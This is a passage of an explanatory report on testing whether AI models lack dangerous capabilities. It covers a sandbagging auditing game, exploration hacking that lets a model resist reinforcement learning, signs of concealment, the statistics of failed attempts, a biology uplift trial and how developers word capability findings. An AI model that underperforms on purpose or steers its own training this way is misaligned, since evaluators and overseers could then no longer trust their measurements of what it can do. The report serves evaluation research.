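In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team looked for sandbaggers by reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It caught one of the two, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no ordinary model. For the final game, the red team trained its sandbaggers to imitate a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked like that model's natural mistakes.

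In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts by hand and with AI agents, and tried to raise scores with solved examples and 16 system prompts, some irrelevant, such as Bible verses. It also used probes, simple classifiers that it had trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones by reading a model's internal activity.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion, phase one | Suspicion, phase two |
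|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Ordinary, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Ordinary, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Ordinary small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified only Oak correctly. It strongly suspected all three ordinary models and called Cedar, a sandbagger, "the only model that should be deployed". Its success with Oak was partly luck. Oak was sandbagging on the hacking challenges, but the team was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test, where it wasn't. To win, the team had to rate its suspicion of a sandbagger at 90 per cent or more, so it probably exaggerated its confidence.

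The false alarms had different causes. Yew was a padded copy of a small model that the blue team already had and knew to be ordinary. Because Yew looked like a larger model, the team expected more from it and became suspicious when it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Baobab scored 49.9 per cent on science questions. An AI agent that read its answers suggested that Baobab had deliberately scored almost exactly half to avoid attention, but similar reasoning could make almost any score look suspicious.

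Prompting also misled the team. Many prompts, including irrelevant ones, raised ordinary models' scores at least as much as the sandbaggers'. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. The probes worked better and gave high deception readings for Cedar on many tests, but Baobab's double negatives also produced high readings. The team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each test, it chose a problem that the suspect model had found hard, trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model, and tested it again. Cedar then scored even higher than it did with its password. The team correctly changed its verdicts on Cedar and Maple but wrongly cleared Oak, so it still classified only two of the five models correctly.

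The team ran out of time to train Oak on hacking challenges, the only tasks on which it was sandbagging. Training on reasoning and programming did not improve Oak's hacking, which made the team less suspicious. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on a single correct hacking solution, and its hacking score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password had raised the score by only 13 points, so the gain from training overstated how much ability Oak had been hiding.

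Training on correct answers also raised false alarms. Baobab gained ten points in science, and the small model the team knew to be ordinary gained ten in reasoning. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100 per cent because the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

The researchers tried further methods after the game, once they knew which models were sandbagging. They added random noise to the models' weights to see whether this would disrupt the sandbagging more than the skill. At the best noise level, scores rose on average by about 9 per cent where a model was sandbagging and by about 4 per cent where it wasn't. The difference was too small and inconsistent to rely on.

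The game had one blue team and ten models across both rounds, so it can't show how often evaluators would miss a sandbagger in practice. The red team also built both final sandbaggers from the same base model. The rules prevented the blue team from working out which model each suspect came from, while a real evaluator could ask the developer for earlier versions. But the game does show that a capable team with weeks to work can miss a sandbagger and accuse ordinary models.

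### Does training on correct answers defeat sandbagging?

Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers concentrate on removing sandbagging instead of detecting it. To learn what a model can do, evaluators can train it on correct answers, test it again and use the higher score. They don't have to know why it scored badly the first time.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers the evaluators choose, so the model can't weaken the training by submitting bad ones. A single solution contains too little to teach a broad skill, so if a model does much better on new problems after training on one, it probably had most of the skill already.

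The experimental evidence is good but narrow. One correct solution was enough to recover the full hidden performance of both sandbaggers in the final game, as long as it came from the test they were sandbagging. This agrees with earlier experiments on password-locked models, and *Exploration Hacking* also reports quick recovery after training on harmless examples. But researchers built all of these models to hide their skills. A model that sandbags because of its own goals might adapt and be harder to unlock.

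The main limit is again that somebody has to supply correct answers. This may be impossible for an open-ended research project, and writing a complete correct answer for some dangerous tasks would itself be dangerous.

Evaluators may not be able to use answers from harmless tasks instead. Training Cedar on one science solution raised its hacking score by 17 points, because it was sandbagging on many kinds of test. Similar training did not raise Oak's hacking score. So a model that hides only one dangerous skill may keep it hidden when evaluators train it on everything else.

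Training a model to stop refusing is not a substitute either. In the auditing game, this training recovered no hidden performance and lowered most scores. A "helpful-only" copy that answers every dangerous question may therefore still be sandbagging.

The amount of training also matters. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a model that kept withholding its findings after light fine-tuning but stopped after more. The model held back on safety work, not on a test of dangerous capabilities, but the same question applies to those tests. If evaluators report only that they "fine-tuned the model", readers can't tell whether more training would have changed the result. Evaluators should report how much training they did and on which tasks.

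Taylor and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model could also recognise the training and perform well only on tasks that resemble it. Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction. If demonstrations from another model disrupt how a reasoning model normally works, the model may do worse after training for a reason unrelated to sandbagging.

There is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning defeats sandbagging when evaluators have correct answers to the kind of task being tested and can train the model enough. Outside evaluators also need the developer's permission to fine-tune the model, and a developer who has trained a model to look weak has a reason to refuse.

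### Why reinforcement learning is a weaker check

Evaluators who can't write correct answers may still be able to recognise them, in which case they can use reinforcement learning. But the model then produces its own training material, and if it never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to reward.

In one common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem and the training compares them. If attempt i earns reward r, and the group has average reward m and standard deviation d, its weight in the training is

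(r − m) / d

A positive result makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If every attempt fails, none is better than the average, so the rewards provide nothing to learn from.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If it succeeds on 30 per cent of attempts, 99.7 per cent of the groups of 16 contain at least one success. If it holds back so consistently that it succeeds on one attempt in 10,000, only about one group in 600 contains a success. The evaluators then see a score that hardly moves, just as they would if the model lacked the skill.

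Researchers use the term exploration hacking for a model strategically avoiding good answers during reinforcement learning, so that training doesn't bring out its ability. *Exploration Hacking* describes models trained to do this on biosecurity or AI research tasks. The models resisted reinforcement learning on those tasks while still doing well on related ones. In principle, a model could also improve a little and then stop well below its real ability, so a rising score doesn't rule out sandbagging.

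This slightly weakens OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning. The biology experiment in *Exploration Hacking* copied parts of that study's method. The biology scores of gpt-oss rose substantially, and nothing suggests that it was hiding a skill, but the training alone could not rule that out.

A model that wasn't built to resist training in this way would have to know that it is in training, tend to reason about the consequences, work out a plan, act on it and keep doing so as the training changes its weights. *Exploration Hacking* reports that leading models can reason explicitly about holding back when they have enough information about their training, and that they did this more often when they picked up the information from their surroundings than when they got it from their instructions. Their main limitation was carrying out such plans rather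 than making them.

The trained models were also detected by monitors that read their reasoning and by monitors that were given only their actions. Adding noise to the models' weights also worked, although it was unreliable in the auditing game. Reinforcement learning is still worth using when nobody can supply correct answers, but a low score at the end is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability unless evaluators have also looked for signs that it was avoiding good answers.

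### Signs of concealment and their innocent explanations

Evaluators can look for patterns that sandbagging would produce, but ordinary models produce all of them too.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | A useful next check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores drop only on dangerous topics | The model refuses, or its developer filtered these topics out of the training data | Harmless questions of similar difficulty |
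| The model fails easy questions but answers hard ones | Its abilities are uneven, or the grader is faulty | Reworded questions and a second grader |
| It scores well below chance | The answer key is wrong, or the questions are misleading | Experts check the key |
| Its answers bunch on a few options | It has a habit of choosing certain positions | The same questions with the options shuffled |
| Its score jumps after one correct example | It has learned the expected format or memorised a routine | The same training on a trusted model |
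| Its reasoning mentions holding back | It considers the idea but still does its best | A comparison with its score on similar tasks |

Scoring below chance looks like the strongest of these signs. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows it from neuropsychologists, who use it to assess people who may be faking an impairment. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will usually get about 25 right, and will get 12 or fewer only about once in 1,000 tests. Someone who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

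Models may sandbag without avoiding correct answers, however. *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), one small model, Llama-3-8B, chose option E 32 per cent of the time and option F 26 per cent. A chance-level score therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging, and shuffling the options may reveal more than the score does.

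Sandbagging may also be rare, and if it is, even a good check will mostly flag ordinary models. Suppose 5 per cent of models sandbag, and a check catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 20 per cent of the others. Of every 1,000 models, it will flag 45 sandbaggers and 190 ordinary models, so about four in five flagged models will be ordinary. Even in the auditing game, where two of the five models were sandbaggers, the blue team accused more ordinary models than sandbaggers in the first phase.

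Evaluators can reduce false accusations by deciding in advance what would clear a model. For example, they might train a trusted model of similar ability on the same correct answer, and treat the suspected model's gain as normal if it is about as large. Without such a rule, they can explain any result as more concealment, as analysts did with Iraq. If they are still suspicious after these checks, they have good reason not to certify that the capability is absent, but they haven't shown that the model has it.

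## How many failed attempts support a claim of absence

Even when evaluators have chosen a good test, drawn out a model's best performance and found no sign that it is holding back, how strongly its failures support a claim of absence depends on how many there are. Three failures are much weaker evidence than three thousand, because a model that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next.

### What a run of failures rules out

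Let p be the probability that the model succeeds on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have made such a result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they can't reject is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent attempts all fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n unless n is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

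Sixty failures in a row are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to 4.9 per cent. At that rate, an attacker with 50 tries has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, evaluators need 299 failures and no successes.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
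| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,422 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5% |

For an attacker with k tries, the figure in the last column is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). An attacker who can try as often as the evaluators did could therefore have a 95 per cent chance of success. To reduce that chance to 10 per cent, the evaluators need to make about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker makes.

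The upper bound is a worst case, not a best guess. An evaluator who first treated every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would, after 60 failures, put the chance of at least one success in the next 50 tries at 45 per cent. Someone with good independent reasons to expect failure would put it lower. The bound applies only to the prompts and tools tested, so more attempts do not make up for weak elicitation.

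Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to public collections of harmful requests, which testers use to see whether a model will comply. A model that complies with one harmful request in 100 would have a 0.5 per cent chance of complying with none of the 520 requests in AdvBench, one of these collections. For a model that complies with one in 1,000, the chance would be 59 per cent. Kaur concludes that these collections are large enough to rule out common failures but far too small to rule out rare, catastrophic ones.

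Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change the odds between two compliance rates, one twice the other. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, 520 refusals cut the odds of the higher rate to about a fourteenth of their earlier value. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the odds fall by less than a quarter. The refusals are stronger evidence when the alternative is a model that never complies, but they still cut the odds of a 0.1 per cent rate only to 59 per cent of their earlier value.

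### Many runs of a few tasks

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If the parents ask their son to fetch the bottle 20 times on one afternoon, the attempts are not independent, because a single cause could make him fail all 20. For example, a neighbour might have borrowed the kitchen chair that day.

AI evaluators usually run a small number of tasks several times each, so sixty failures might come from ten runs of each of six tasks. In the extreme case where the model either always solves a given task or never does, the repeats add no information and the evaluators effectively have six trials. The upper bound on the share of similar tasks that the model can do is then 39 per cent, instead of the 4.9 per cent that sixty independent trials would give. More runs of the same six tasks would not lower this bound, but failures on new tasks would.

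Most cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe them with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. A common correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task. With ten runs per task and a ρ of 0.1, sixty trials are worth about 32. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task. In that model, the upper bound after 60 failures is about 7 per cent if ρ is 0.1 and 16 per cent if ρ is 0.5.

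When every run fails, evaluators can't estimate ρ from the results, because the outcomes don't vary. They have to estimate it from other models that sometimes succeed, and statistical tools for this exist. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, presents a framework for evaluations in which runs belong to tasks and tasks belong to larger groups. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the American standards agency NIST, use related statistical models to estimate how difficult each question is and where the variation in scores comes from.

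The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a hacking task a model can complete. To account for its choice of tasks, it repeatedly redraws both the tasks and the runs at random and checks how much the estimate changes. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that its suite has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and that a larger set might have included long tasks that models find easier or harder.

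A suite with few tests near a danger threshold will also be slow to show that a model has crossed it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe tests spread along a single scale of danger. If the tests have a constant sensitivity k, and a model has passed the threshold by a distance d, the chance that every test above the threshold fails to detect this is e^(−kd). That chance falls to 5 per cent only when d reaches about 3/k, which is the rule of three again. The formula gives evaluators a reason to concentrate new tests around the threshold, where a miss would change a decision, even though dangerous abilities don't lie on one scale.

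Evaluators also have to say what they are counting. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report what share of those were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses. Kaur also points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would require a different expert to start from the beginning.

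### Long tasks that fail at one step

A test that counts only complete successes can hide a lot of progress. If a task has 32 steps and a model completes each with probability r, it finishes the task with probability r³². At 90 per cent per step, it finishes about 3 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent, about 52 per cent of the time. A model at 90 per cent per step would fail all of ten attempts 71 per cent of the time. Evaluators could easily certify that this model cannot do the task, and shortly afterwards a modest improvement could let its successor do it about half the time.

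AISI has a test of this length called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. If the rate is 30 per cent, an evaluator would see no successes in three attempts about a third of the time, and none in five attempts 17 per cent of the time.

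AISI had run several earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, only five times each with the full budget of 100 million tokens. Five failures leave an upper bound of 45 per cent on a model's success rate, so the number of completed attacks could not show that these models were worse than Mythos Preview.

The number of completed steps is more informative than the number of successes. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished the attack but averaged 16 steps, so reporting only "no successes in ten attempts" would have made it look much further from success than it was. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses data from the same range and groups the 32 steps into nine milestones to give runs credit for partial progress.

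Averages can mislead too, because some steps are harder than others. If the steps were equally hard and independent, an average of 16 steps would mean that Opus 4.6 completed each one about 95 per cent of the time and should have finished about 22 per cent of its attempts. The chance of all ten attempts failing would then be only about 9 per cent. More probably, a few hard steps stopped it. If so, a single improvement might let a model complete many more steps. Evaluators can check for this by starting some runs just after the step where the model usually gets stuck.

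A second AISI range, "Cooling Tower", shows why that is worth doing. It simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck earlier, in the range's ordinary office computers. A newer version of the same model later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

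The newer version also finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. On its own, this is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 37 per cent of the time. The first successes on Cooling Tower are further evidence that the model improved.

A model is also more likely to finish a long task if it can recover from mistakes. If a model that completes each step 90 per cent of the time can notice a failure and retry once, and the retry is independent of the first attempt, its success rate per step rises to 99 per cent. Its chance of completing 32 steps then rises from about 3 per cent to about 72 per cent. On a real network, however, a failed step may alert the defenders. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against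 a well-defended system.

### Planning a test that can support absence

To test for the absence of a dangerous capability, evaluators have to start by assuming that the model has it, whereas researchers ordinarily assume that there is no effect and look for evidence against that assumption. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi set this out as a one-sided test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Evaluators choose a success rate that would be dangerous, assume that the model reaches it, and certify absence only if the results they observed would then be very unlikely. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this test to published evaluations and find that several widely cited claims of absence rest on too few trials for the thresholds in the policies they support.

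The rule of three is the simplest test of this kind, but it often rejects models that succeed very rarely. If the dangerous rate is 1 per cent and a model's true rate is 0.1 per cent, there is about a 26 per cent chance that at least one of 299 attempts will succeed and the evaluators will refuse to certify a model that meets their standard. The test's power, the chance that it certifies such a model, is 74 per cent. If the evaluators run 473 attempts and allow one success, the power rises to 92 per cent, while the risk of wrongly certifying a model with a 1 per cent rate stays at 5 per cent.

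If the evaluators allow a success among the attempts, they can claim only that the model rarely does the task, which gives little assurance if an attacker can easily retry.

A sequential test can require fewer attempts than a fixed one, because evaluators check the evidence after every attempt and stop once it is strong enough. Suppose a success rate of 5 per cent is dangerous and 1 per cent is acceptable. A fixed test with a 5 per cent risk of wrong certification could use 153 attempts and allow three successes. In a sequential test, evaluators divide the probability of the results so far at a 1 per cent success rate by their probability at 5 per cent. Each failed attempt multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success divides it by five. Evaluators certify when the ratio reaches 18 and refuse to certify when it falls to about 0.1.

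With these settings, a model passes if it fails 71 times in a row, and each success adds 39 to the number of failures required. Testing a model with a true success rate of 1 per cent takes roughly 105 attempts on average, about a third fewer than in the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average reductions of up to 40 per cent when the capability is absent.

The saving in attempts depends on tolerating some successes. If a single success is enough to refuse certification, evaluators still need all 299 failures to put the success rate below 1 per cent, so stopping early shortens the test only for models that have the capability. For a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the test would end after about 95 attempts on average. Evaluators also need to fix the stopping rule in advance. If they stop when they like the result and carry on when they don't, they will certify dangerous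 models more often than the stated 5 per cent.

The 5 per cent standard is a convention. Kaur instead derives a standard from how harmful each error would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be dangerous as acceptable, the evidence has to cut the odds of danger to 1 to 100. Meeting that standard takes 915 failed attempts if a dangerous model would succeed 1 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 0.5 per cent. It takes 9,204 if the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. When trials are expensive, a more sensitive test is better than a longer one. Kaur calculates that if a campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, its failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 failed prompts at those lower rates.

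### No significant difference

Uplift is how much a model's help raises a person's success at a harmful task. Trials measure it by giving the model to only some participants and comparing the groups. Developers can be tempted to treat "no significant difference" between the groups as a finding that there is no uplift.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to have only the internet and 77 to also have the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.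 The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant. If one more person with AI had succeeded and one more without it had failed, the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's would have moved from 0.79 to 1.23. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result was compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

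The trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and outside forecasters expected 12 and 27 per cent. At the success rates observed, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

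Other results from the trial suggest that AI did help somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

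Completing some of the steps is some evidence of capability, because a person who gets further may finish with more time. But it is a weaker proxy for the threat than finishing, since a person can complete most of the steps and still have no virus. Researchers who switch to a more common outcome gain statistical power, but they have to argue again that the outcome measures the threat.

The trial also does not estimate the worst case, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result that way. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource. Practised users with later models might do better. The trial also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

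### Testing for a difference small enough to ignore

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests for results like this one. Researchers first set upper and lower limits between which an effect would be too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject effects above the upper limit and one to reject effects below the lower limit. If both tests reject at the 5 per cent level, the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between the limits, and the researchers can claim that any effect is too small to matter. For a dangerous capability, usually only the upper limit is important, because an effect below the lower limit would mean that the model makes attackers less effective.

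Whether the laboratory trial supports a claim of absence depends on how large an effect the claim rules out. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase in success as an example of a worrying effect. The trial's intervals end at 2.62, so it supports the claim that these models did not multiply novices' success by five. It does not support the claim that they did not double it, since even the narrower 90 per cent interval would extend past 2. A regulator who thinks that many people might attempt an attack could reasonably worry about a doubling. Researchers should therefore set the limit before they see the data, because otherwise they could choose one that their interval happens to satisfy.

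The limit also determines how many people a trial needs. If a is the success rate without AI and b is the rate with the smallest effect of concern, each group needs about

(u + v)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

people. Here u is 1.645 for a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and v is 1.28 for 90 per cent power or 1.645 for 95 per cent. With the rates that Hong and colleagues planned for and 90 per cent power, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they aimed for. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95 per cent power to guard against false negatives. Starting from the 6.6 per cent that the internet group achieved, that would take about 44 people per group to detect a fivefold increase and about 440 to detect a doubling.

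Researchers must guess the success rate without AI before the trial starts, and a wrong guess can ruin the plan, as it did here. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials. A ratio is also a poor measure when the task is so hard that nobody succeeds without AI, because any success with AI makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the model has made something newly possible.

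Advice on testing for many dangers at once seems to conflict. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of error by the number of tests. For 20 capabilities, each test's risk falls from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and showing a rate below 1 per cent takes 597 failed attempts instead of 299. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the correction can hide real risks and want researchers to report uncorrected results as well.

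Correcting for multiple tests makes each test stricter, and the effect depends on what the test assumes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that the capability is present until the trials show otherwise, so the correction makes it harder to certify absence. An ordinary uplift study assumes that the model gives no help until the data show otherwise, so the correction makes danger harder to detect. Even in the first case, the correction matters mainly when a developer publishes, say, 20 separate findings and wants all of them to be right. If the developer will release a model only when it passes all 20 tests, a model with any one of the capabilities at the dangerous rate has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, even without the correction.

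## Wording, margin and expiry of the finding

Developers can describe the same test scores in different words, and the wording can affect which safeguards a model gets. A developer that writes "the model has not reached the threshold" can usually release it without stronger safeguards, while one that writes "we cannot rule out that it has" normally adds them.

### The wordings in use

| Wording | What the issuer claims | What usually follows |
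|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | The capability is very unlikely to be present | No stronger safeguards |
| Not reached | The capability is probably absent | No stronger safeguards, or a few as a precaution |
| No evidence of | A search found nothing | It depends how good the search was |
| Cannot rule out | The evidence is too weak to show absence | More tests, often with stronger safeguards meanwhile |
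| Treated as reached | Nothing definite about the model's ability | Stronger safeguards, which the issuer may later remove |
| Reached | The capability is present | Stronger safeguards |

"No evidence of" a capability sounds like "not reached", but it means only that the issuer looked and found none. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model Anthropic released on 22 September, reports "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" in cybersecurity. How reassuring that is depends on how good the tests were.

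"Cannot rule out" is true of almost any model, so readers need to know the issuer's standard for ruling something out. If two companies both estimate a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous capability, one that requires a probability below 1 per cent will say it cannot rule the capability out, while one that requires only a probability below 20 per cent will say it has ruled it out. Both could prevent the confusion by publishing the probability.

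When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model needed the safeguards its policy called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests for that level. Anthropic had not determined that the safeguards were needed, but it applied them as a precaution and said it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. In the same announcement, it ruled out the need for anything stronger than ASL-3, so it still relied on a finding that the model lacked the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards.

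A reader responding to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The reader also wondered whether the wording meant that Anthropic had not technically broken an earlier commitment. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but the company's obligations may differ, since it can remove a precaution without retracting a finding.

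Precautions can also leave it unclear for a long time whether a model has a dangerous capability. In September 2026, Anthropic still wrote that it "treats" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern making known chemical or biological weapons. This precaution protects the public, but it doesn't give evaluators a model known to have these capabilities that they could use to check their tests.

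### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution. Less than seven months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical, the level above High.

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by 18 August the company had "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may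 meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently published flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

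The rating still required judgement. The threshold refers to "many" systems, but OpenAI's published examples from the expert assessments were one browser and one operating system. Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39 per cent of its Hard challenges and none of its Elite ones. A company that wanted to write "not reached" could have cited either fact, so OpenAI deserves some credit for the rating.

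In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and rated both Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's tests remained unsolved. Even if those were 15 independent trials, 15 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 18 per cent.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. According to the passages that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that Astra had reached High in AI self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems, but Sol had not. Mowshowitz doubted that either model deserved a Critical rating in biology, but he wasn't confident. Some biology scores had fallen slightly, while Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. The fall could be noise or sandbagging (deliberate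 underperformance). If OpenAI reported only "not reached", readers would not know whether it had investigated the fall.

### When the threshold itself changes

A finding of "not reached" also depends on the exact wording of the threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns new chemical and biological weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold once described a model that could help expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The revised text, which Anthropic calls a clarification, requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon.

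A model could plausibly help an expert team a great deal without being able to replace a leading specialist, so it might have met the old wording but not the new one. Anthropic's case that Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities fits the revised wording because it relies on the model's limited ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. The company may have good reasons for the revision, but readers can't compare findings from before and after it unless each finding includes the full text of the threshold.

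### How much margin to leave

A safety margin is the gap an issuer requires between a model's measured ability and the level the issuer considers dangerous. The AI Security Institute advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach a threshold. Close to the threshold, it matters more whether the tests measure the real danger, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is sandbagging.

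Suppose a test has a threshold of 60 points and its combined error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The table gives the chance that a model's true level is above 60. The last column assumes that better elicitation would add 8 points on average.

| Measured score | Chance it is above the threshold | Chance if the test missed eight points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
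| 45 | 7% | 24% |
| 55 | 31% | 62% |

All three scores are below the threshold, so a developer could describe each as "not reached". The same elicitation error hardly matters at 30 points, but at 55 it means the model is more likely than not above the threshold.

Bova and colleagues' model of testing could be used to choose the margin. In it, tests with a constant sensitivity k underestimate the true level of danger by more than 3/k only one time in 20. Suppose k is 1 and each unit on the scale of danger is a doubling in the length of task an AI model can complete. For 95 per cent confidence, the margin should then be three doublings, so the longest task the AI model completes should be at most an eighth of the dangerous length.

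Developers can also use up a margin gradually by comparing each model with the last. Anthropic's case on CB-2 for Opus 5.5 rests partly on the model differing only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 in that model's *System Card* (2026). If each of seven models is 10 per cent better than the one before, the seventh is almost twice as capable as the model originally cleared. Developers could detect this drift by also comparing every new model with the original one.

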